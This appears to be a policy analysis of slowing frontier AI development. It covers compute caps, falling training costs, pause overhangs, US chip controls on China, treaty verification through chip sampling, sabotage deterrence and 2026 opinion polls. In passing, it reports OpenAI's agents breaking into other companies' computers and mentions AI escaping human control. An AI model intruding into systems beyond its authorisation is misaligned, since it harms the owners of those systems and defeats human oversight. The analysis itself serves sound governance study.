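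Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Researchers usually measure how much the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold reduction a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about sixfold with a statistical model, and about tenfold by looking for models that equalled earlier ones with less compute. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) averages the trends at many levels of ability. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

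| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 5 to 12 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months |

The estimates differ so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after its rival Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, compute needs would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

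These figures may also overstate how quickly a forbidden system would get cheaper. Developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example from Epoch AI, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's ability for 3 per cent of its training compute. Rule-breakers cannot distil a forbidden system if the limit holds from the start, because nobody will have built one, but they may be able to if companies adopt the limit after training one in private.

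### What a forbidden training run might cost

Suppose a forbidden training run costs $100 million today. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and the compute that the run needs halves every year. These rates are invented, and slower than most recent estimates. After ten years, computing costs a sixteenth as much and the run needs 1/1,024 of the compute, so its cost is

$100 million / (16 × 1,024) = about $6,100

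The table compares this with cases in which restraint also stops chips from getting cheaper, or slows progress in methods so much that the compute needed halves only every four years.

| | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 10 years | Falls to $1 million after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve at full speed | $780,000 | $6,100 | 4.7 years |
| Chips stop improving | $3.1 million | $98,000 | 6.6 years |
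| Methods slow down | $10.5 million | $1.1 million | 10 years |
| Methods slow down and chips stop improving | $42 million | $18 million | 27 years |

At these rates, slowing research would do more to keep the run expensive than freezing chip progress. Doing both would keep it too expensive for individuals and small firms for decades, though not for governments or large companies. With neither restraint, if chips keep improving at the recent rate and methods improve threefold each year, the cost would fall to $1 million in about three years.

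A company that already spends billions on AI would hardly notice a saving of $99 million. Falling costs matter mainly because they let newcomers try to break a limit, and because smaller training runs are harder to detect. These costs cover only computing, and a newcomer would also need skilled staff, data and money for failed attempts.

### Whether small experiments are enough

If small groups can find better methods with a few chips, a cap on compute won't slow algorithmic progress much. To test this, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute the original experiments took for 36 innovations used in the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the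 innovations took almost no compute to test, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a cap of eight H100s, a common AI chip. But the experiments' hardware needs roughly doubled each year. If that growth continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The study also leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model.

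Most of the gain may appear in that later work. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of these methods on small models and, even after adding published estimates for others, could account for less than a 100-fold reduction. They then found that the transformer needed about 1/8 as much compute as the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest level of prediction, and about 1/29 as much to reach a higher level. When they projected their results to the large training runs of 2023, the total reduction came to 3,360-fold, mostly from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data.

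If this is right, a cap on compute slows research. Developers can't get the full benefit of a new method, and they may never discover it, because it looks unimpressive in a small test. People with little compute also gain less from published methods. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of better methods brought perhaps a twentyfold gain, less than the gain from better chips. The cost of a forbidden run might therefore fall more slowly over time for smaller runs. But Gundlach and colleagues ran tiny experiments, and Epoch AI points out that they had to extrapolate across a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

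Small experiments still produce improvements. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants keep setting records, although we can't tell from the contest which of their tricks would work in a large model.

A simple model shows what would happen if research depended entirely on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), the efficiency of methods, A, improves at a rate proportional to

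A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, halving the growth rate of E halves the growth rate of A. If a cap freezes E, methods still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. For example, if β = 1 and methods had been doubling in efficiency every year, then after ten years with E frozen they would be about 8 times as efficient, compared with 1,024 times if they had kept doubling. The slow case in the cost table assumes 5.7 times, so it is plausible if compute is the only thing limiting research.

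### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out an acceleration driven by AI systems doing research, because it treats compute as the only input. Eth and Davidson make a case for such an acceleration, assuming a fixed stock of chips. They expect that once AI can do all the research, developers could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. The AI researchers would still have to share the chips for their experiments, and each new generation of AI could take months to train. But with better methods, experiments and training need less compute, so these obstacles might not stop the acceleration. If they didn't, rules based on compute would quickly become outdated.

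An Epoch AI author expects a shortage of compute to hold AI researchers back, but sees a 15 per cent chance of a roughly 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automating research. That would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to $1,000.

A cap on training doesn't prevent this, because a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Peter Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to monitor how people use such models, even on small groups of chips, as well as how they train them. A cap on all research compute, like Larsen and Dean's, would cover AI systems doing research at the companies it applies to, but not someone with a stolen or published copy of the model. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a slowdown that began now could not rely on supervising only human researchers.

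### Whether a cheap model would still be dangerous

By the time an individual can afford today's forbidden model, the world may be better protected against it. If software companies have fixed the flaws that the model could exploit, an attacker will need a stronger model. Suppose that each year, better defences double the compute needed to do serious harm. In the cost example, this would cancel out the gains from better methods, and a dangerous run would still cost about $6.3 million after ten years.

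This is most plausible for hacking, because defenders can use permitted models to find and repair flaws first. Defences against engineered diseases take longer to build. Defences would help least against a system that could improve itself, because its ability wouldn't stay at the level defenders had prepared for. Progress in making AI safe doesn't remove the danger either. In the discussion under Matthew Barnett's essay, Manheim argued that even when careful developers know how to build safe systems, others will probably be able to build unsafe ones.

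### Tightening the rule over time

Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10^26 operations has to drop to about 4 × 10^23 after five years and 1.7 × 10^21 after ten. The last figure is close to what was used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could perform that many operations in seven weeks, so inspectors would have to track individual chips. The lower limit would also forbid much harmless work.

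Peter Barnett therefore wants to slow the improvement itself. His plan would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes AI more capable or lets people train a model across many scattered sites. He thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. His colleague Scher explains why a draft MIRI treaty covers both chips and research (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025): "If you only banned one of these, the other would continue."

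Chips are the easier part of a limit to enforce. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main component of all advanced AI chips, so a government could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. The draft covers any set of chips with at least the computing power of eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000, and excludes gaming hardware.

A ban on research would be much more intrusive. Scher counts 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and perhaps 100,000 people in the wider field, and suggests that inspectors could interview them. He calls verifying compliance a weak point of the plan and expects it to become much harder once AI does the research. The ban might also violate the US constitution's protection of speech. US law already makes some nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the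 courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

Matthew Barnett objects that halting progress in AI methods would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He also fears that the distrust and corruption created by such a regime would outlast the ban. One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept totalitarian rule. If so, stricter enforcement is more likely to end the ban than to produce a police state, but that is still a reason to doubt that a ban could last for decades.

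Waiting is also risky, because governments can't undo some changes later. Peter Barnett thinks they could repair a faulty monitoring system but would have difficulty collecting chips that had spread around the world. Withdrawing a published method or a dangerous model would be almost impossible. Nobody knows in advance how much spread is too much, so he recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated now, even if governments never decide to stop AI.

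### What builds up during a pause

During a pause on training stronger models, chip factories would keep running and companies would keep buying chips to serve customers. Researchers could keep looking for better methods, and companies could prepare training data and practice tasks for the next model. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress. The additional chips, methods and training material would all add to the overhang, the unused potential that developers could use when the pause ended. The untapped potential of existing models would add less, because customers could use it during the pause.

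Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth rates for estimating the size of the jump. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods triple that gain, developers normally gain 15-fold a year, and a two-year pause holds back a 225-fold gain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The table assumes that the total stock of chips grows at the same rate, and that developers use the same share of it for training after the pause as before.

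| During a two-year pause | Jump possible at the end | Time behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply and research continue at full speed | 56-fold | 6 months |
| Both continue at half speed | 7.5-fold | 15 months |
| Both stop | None | 24 months |

In the first case, a two-year pause delays AI by only six months. Developers could make up those six months by using a larger share of their chips for training or by training for longer. Some people therefore think a slowdown gains little and may do harm. Matthew Barnett warned that capabilities could leap "almost overnight", and that a longer pause would cause a bigger leap. Researchers would then face a much stronger model straight away, instead of learning from a series of slightly stronger ones.

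The jump would be smaller if chip-making and research slowed as well. Both would probably slow somewhat even without a rule, since a pause would reduce demand for chips and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, make methods improve more slowly. A short pause would slow them less, because the largest data centres take about two years to build and those already under construction would still open. Governments could also raise the limit in steps afterwards, although Matthew Barnett thinks fear of a jump might lead them to keep extending the pause.

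Even if developers caught up completely after a pause, it could still gain time for safety work, depending on when it began. Suppose the frontier returns to its old trend as soon as a two-year pause ends. If developers would otherwise have reached a dangerous level three months after the pause began, they now reach it after two years, which gives safety researchers 21 more months. If they would have reached it after five years, they still reach it then, so the pause could help only if safety work sped up during it.

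## Agreed and imposed slowdowns between states

Governments can agree that each will hold back its own AI developers. A government can also slow a rival without the rival's consent by withholding the chips the rival needs. Both approaches can delay AI, but they have different effects on the willingness to improve it.

In an earlier example, a government gained a net $0.5 billion from taking the next step in capability, but only because it valued staying ahead of a rival's army at $6 billion. If a treaty reliably stopped the rival too, a government that had only feared falling behind would no longer get that $6 billion benefit, and taking the step would leave it $5.5 billion worse off. A government that wanted to dominate its rival would still get the benefit, so it might sign the treaty and cheat.

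If the rival withheld chips instead, the step might cost $1 billion more. Going ahead would then leave the government $0.5 billion worse off, so it would wait, though it would fear its rival as much as before. If the chip ban alarmed it so much that it valued keeping up at $8 billion, it would go ahead despite the higher cost, and it would also want to make its own chips.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to study the effects of Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to nuclear weapons, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

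### American chip controls on China

The main attempt to slow another country's AI is the United States' export controls on China, in place since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes their aim as limiting the compute Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI. The rules have tightened over time, with several reversals.

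| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence to send China the fastest AI chips or the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | New thresholds also cover chips that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the first rule |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declines to enforce |
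| April to August 2025 | The government blocks sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allows them for a share of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence for chips in data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

Before the latest rule, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a country such as Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says the rule should stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way. The rule applies worldwide once a data centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 H100s according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*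 (2026).

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in three months, about a fortieth of the 10^26 that California uses to define a frontier model. A company could try to rent smaller amounts in many places, but the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. Chip sellers also now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't appear before mid-February 2027.

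### How far behind Chinese developers are

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. They counted the site's cooling units in satellite photographs and estimated how much heat these could remove, and from this how much electricity the computers could use. They inferred the types of chip from Huawei's sales. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

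The gap in chip production is wider. Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and its main chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude that Huawei's total computing power output will be about 1/25 of Nvidia's, and they expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. The controls contribute directly to this gap by preventing Huawei's manufacturer from buying the machines that print the densest chips. Chinese versions will probably not be ready until after 2030.

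Chinese AI models lag behind American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that their own models lagged by roughly three to six months.

A rough calculation shows how small that is. The previous section used a combined gain of 15-fold a year from compute and methods. At that rate, Chinese developers with the same methods but only a fourteenth of the compute would be about a year behind American developers. The actual lag is shorter, perhaps because developers seldom need all of their largest data centre to train one model, and also because Chinese developers have made up for the shortage in other ways.

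The new rule may lengthen the lag. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its present speed or less. But this is only the company's forecast, and models released less often may improve more each time.

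Another developer, Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed that date and may now need until early 2027 or later. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, a model about a quarter of the size, and said that a new design let the smaller model match models three to four times as large. Even if that claim is only partly true, a shortage of chips can lead developers to find methods that need fewer of them.

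### Overseas chips, distillation and Huawei

The simplest response to the controls was for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad, and the new rule is already affecting these rentals. The News International reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. According to The Business Times, the price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. If the rule caused that fall, slowing Chinese developers has made compute slightly cheaper for their American competitors.

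Advanced chips also reach China through smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

Developers can also make up for missing compute by distillation. They send a stronger model millions of questions and train their own model on its answers, which gives them some of the benefit of training that another company paid for. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. American companies have since become better at blocking distillation, and one of The Business Times' sources said GLM-5.5 was delayed partly for this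 reason. DeepSeek's researchers thought that losing distillation altogether could lengthen their lag to nine months.

If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to distil, so they would probably slow down too. Distillation also helps a developer catch up much more than it helps it overtake. So a lead may limit a slowdown less than it appears to if the rival is partly learning from the leader. Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead at first, but it would also give Chinese developers more reason to learn to advance without American models.

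Huawei's chips have begun to replace Nvidia's for some work. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model for customers is easier than training one, which needs thousands of chips to work together without faults. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, met persistent problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Still, each Huawei chip that serves customers can free an Nvidia chip for training.

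Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and it plans systems of 8,192 chips. But it doesn't make enough chips even for China. Shilov (2026) reported in September that the company had put off the global rollout of its AI chips (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it on

The controls have almost certainly reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. Chinese demand exceeds supply, and Chinese companies cannot buy the best chipmaking machines at any price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

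It is much less clear how much the controls slowed Chinese models. The lag this autumn was no longer than its average since 2023, but this doesn't mean the controls achieved little, because Chinese developers might otherwise have drawn level or taken the lead. American progress also sped up in 2026, so Chinese progress must have sped up too for the lag not to grow. The evidence doesn't show how much of that increase came from distillation, rented chips or Chinese developers' own research.

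China wanted to make its own chips before the US export controls. It set up a national fund for chip-making in 2014 and published the industrial plan Made in China 2025 the following year. But the controls probably strengthened that wish, and they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, citing worries about hidden security flaws. Even so, a government that only wanted as much compute as possible, as soon as possible, would have let companies buy the chips.

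The controls can therefore slow China for some years but also make it harder to slow later. If Somala and Bye are right, Huawei will not catch up before 2030, so the controls could help a slowdown that only needs to last until then. After that, if China had a complete chip industry, the United States would have much less to withhold.

Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it seeks coordination with China. These aims partly conflict, because a country that is far behind has less reason to accept a limit. Chinese officials could see a freeze at today's level as a way to make the American lead permanent. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a verified limit, but that would let China buy the chips it would need to cheat.

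### What inspectors would have to check

States that agree to slow down need to know how many AI chips each of them has, where the chips are, and what they are used for. Tracking new chips from the factory would be the easiest part, though China's growing chip industry would add factories that foreign inspectors know less about.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. Cottier and Bye's work shows that satellite images can show cooling equipment and power lines, but estimates of the number of chips inside are imprecise. Their 90 per cent range for the Inner Mongolian site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so imagery could fail to reveal a secret addition of tens of thousands of chips. It also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

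Inspectors need access to a company's chips to find out what it has trained on them. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it is working on. The chip would turn the record into a short code, which reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if the company changed the record later. Inspectors would collect codes from a random sample of chips. The company would then have to show them a training history that explained the codes, and the inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check it.

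The sample can be small. If a forbidden run uses 1,000 of a country's 100,000 declared chips, each chip that inspectors choose at random has a 1 per cent chance of being part of it. The chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one is

1 − 0.99^n

Sampling 230 chips gives inspectors a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run, and sampling 460 gives them a 99 per cent chance. If the same run were hidden among a million chips, they would need to sample ten times as many for the same chance. Inspectors cannot use this method on chips that nobody declared. If the middle estimate of smuggling is right, China received more undeclared chips in 2024 than Huawei has running at its Inner Mongolian site. Inspectors also cannot detect better training methods by sampling chips.

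### Why quick detection might be enough

Verification can deter cheating without making it impossible. A state that cheats gets ahead only until the others find out and respond. If they respond quickly, it gains a small lead and loses the agreement, so it does better to comply. Suppose cheating brings a state $4 billion for each month before the others respond, and the collapse of the agreement then costs it $20 billion. Cheating pays only if the others take more than five months to respond. Quick detection and response would also reassure states in a stag hunt, since none would have to fear falling far behind.

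How much a cheater gains depends on how fast AI can improve. In the table's scenario, an agreement limits two states to half speed, and one of them secretly goes at full speed until the other does too.

| Time until the other state responds | Lead gained at full speed | Advantage if capability doubles every six months | Advantage if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 12% | 2-fold |
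| 6 months | 3 months | 41% | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2-fold | 64-fold |

At the slower rate, responding to cheating within six months would probably be quick enough. If AI were rapidly improving itself, even two months could give the cheater a decisive lead. The argument is therefore most reliable if the agreement begins before that acceleration or prevents it.

Detecting a violation also doesn't ensure a response. A government has to believe its inspectors, decide what to do, and then impose penalties or restart its own projects, whose staff may have left. False alarms would make it hesitate. Suppose inspectors check 100 data centres a month and wrongly report a violation in 1 per cent of checks. Over five years they would raise about 60 false alarms. If they also caught the only real violation in that time, just one alarm in 61 would be genuine. Governments would have to investigate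 each alarm before acting, which would give a real cheater more time.

A state can also prepare to leave an agreement without breaking its rules, as the Soviet Union evidently did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Under an AI slowdown, a state could stockpile chips, collect training data and plan a large training run, then start the run on the day it withdraws. Its rivals would detect the run immediately, but they would still be behind unless they had prepared as well. An agreement can reduce this risk by limiting chips or by requiring long notice before a state withdraws.

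### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed treaty proposal. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would control chips and research, ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using today's AI. The ban would last until developers could proceed without risking a catastrophe.

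Members would use trade restrictions to press other countries to join. As a last resort, they could disable the data centres of a state that was close to building superintelligence, by force if necessary.

The main objection is that governments won't sign. Developers used more than 10^24 operations for a single model years ago, so the treaty would require the two leading countries to stop well below what they can already do. A government would accept that only if it thought superintelligence would probably be disastrous for whoever built it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist, but they think the treaty would work technically if states adopted it now. A disaster could change governments' minds, and an existing draft would then save time. But the plan gets harder to carry out the longer governments wait, because forbidden training runs keep getting cheaper.

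### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could restrain one another without a treaty. They say no major power would tolerate a rival's attempt to dominate it with superintelligence, so each would sabotage such a project. A state could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes relations between the great powers. They suggest that states make it more stable by agreeing on which steps would provoke which response and by building data centres away from cities.

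The threat reduces a government's incentive to improve AI, because a bid for dominance would probably fail. It could therefore restrain even a government that sees no danger in AI itself.

The main objection is that a state may not know when to strike, or whether a strike would work. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, and a rival's data centre may be training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. A state could act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a false alarm if it acts on suspicion. A sabotaged developer may also keep a copy of its model elsewhere and continue on other chips. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. States that expected sabotage would also hide and scatter their data centres,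 which would make an agreed limit harder to verify.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed to anything as strong as either proposal. The most concrete step came in September, when the US and China decided, after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

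*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue". The names differ mostly because Trump dislikes the term AI. The difference would matter in a treaty, though, because a limit on superintelligence would cover far fewer systems than a limit on AI.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan in November before talks due in Shenzhen. The US and China would share their methods for testing advanced models before release, and each could alert the other directly about a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two countries to keep competing. The arrangement contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race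 with China* (2026). Public statements also leave out who would staff the alert channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A hotline could still make a later agreement more stable, because a government that received an ambiguous warning could ask about it before reacting. But it works only if the other side answers and tells the truth. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state would also be slow to report an accident that revealed how advanced its secret models were.

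As Amodei describes it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about what companies should do. He writes that it advocated steps across the industry like Anthropic's hosting of outside evaluators. Such evaluators could supply some of the facts other countries would need before trusting an American slowdown. But China would have little reason to believe evaluators whom American companies had chosen and could dismiss. It would probably want its own inspectors or a neutral body, and would have to offer the same access in return.

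Britain wants a broader group of countries to agree on principles. It takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027, and plans to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
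- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these restricts how capable AI may become or how fast it may improve. A government could sign the compact and keep racing, so the compact should be easier to agree but would not itself slow anyone down. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Without them, the compact would leave out most frontier developers.

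Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami. Common tests would be useful even to governments that do not yet intend to slow down, because they cannot agree on a limit to capability until they measure it the same way.

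## Whether the public would go on supporting a slowdown

A government that agrees to slow AI also has to sustain the agreement at home through elections, lobbying and bad economic news. Besides majority support in polls, this requires people to keep accepting the slowdown's drawbacks once they can see them, and to accept that whoever sets the pace has the right to do so. Pollsters have measured majority support many times, but nobody has yet been able to measure how people respond to the actual drawbacks of a slowdown.

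### The pace of AI in the polls

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too fast.

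That share has hardly changed this year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put it at 63 per cent in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that a poll by YouGov and The Economist put it at 71 per cent in May. YouGov found 63 per cent in July. These pollsters use different samples and questions, so small differences between their results mean little. The polls show no sign that many more people became worried about speed after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers, or after the heads of the AI companies endorsed a slower pace.

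Other attitudes have worsened. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent last year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Among people under 30, nearly half think so. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that in March, 74 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. More Americans were using AI over the same period, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but so far this has not made people like it more.

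There is less evidence from other countries, and much of it concerns AI in general. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans (Billy Perrigo, *Time*). Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, observe at the outset that AI has not yet strongly polarised politics in rich democracies. In a survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. A Chinese government that agreed to a slowdown might therefore find it harder than an American one to justify the decision to its public, though it also has more power to suppress complaints.

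### From "too fast" to a limit

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose any rule that would slow it. Poll answers depend heavily on what rule the pollster describes and what the alternative is. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that, of 1,509 adults surveyed in summer 2025, 67 per cent favoured and 16 per cent opposed pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". The question introduced the pause as an idea some experts had proposed, and it mentioned no drawbacks.

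*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies.

| More restrictive option | Alternative | Chose the restrictive option | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
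| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

The ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 46 points but lost to safety standards by 45. Under no regulation, users were responsible for illegal activity. The safety standards required companies to guard against extreme risks, such as AI escaping human control, but didn't require anyone to slow down. Many of the ban's supporters evidently wanted some control over AI and would accept a ban if no other control was on offer. In *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News similarly summarized its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

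Polls can also overstate support for a slowdown because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In the same June survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Taken literally, that is a limit on capability. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* covers older polling by the Sentience Institute, in which 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI, but 37 per cent said they opposed it when the statement was reversed. The two figures add up to 108 per cent, so some people's answers must have depended on the wording. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) deals with this by averaging answers to statements for and against, and by scoring support for slowing AI separately from support for banning some kinds of it.

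### When the question names a cost

Support for caution on AI stays high when pollsters mention that it would slow development or delay breakthroughs. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred faster development. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later.

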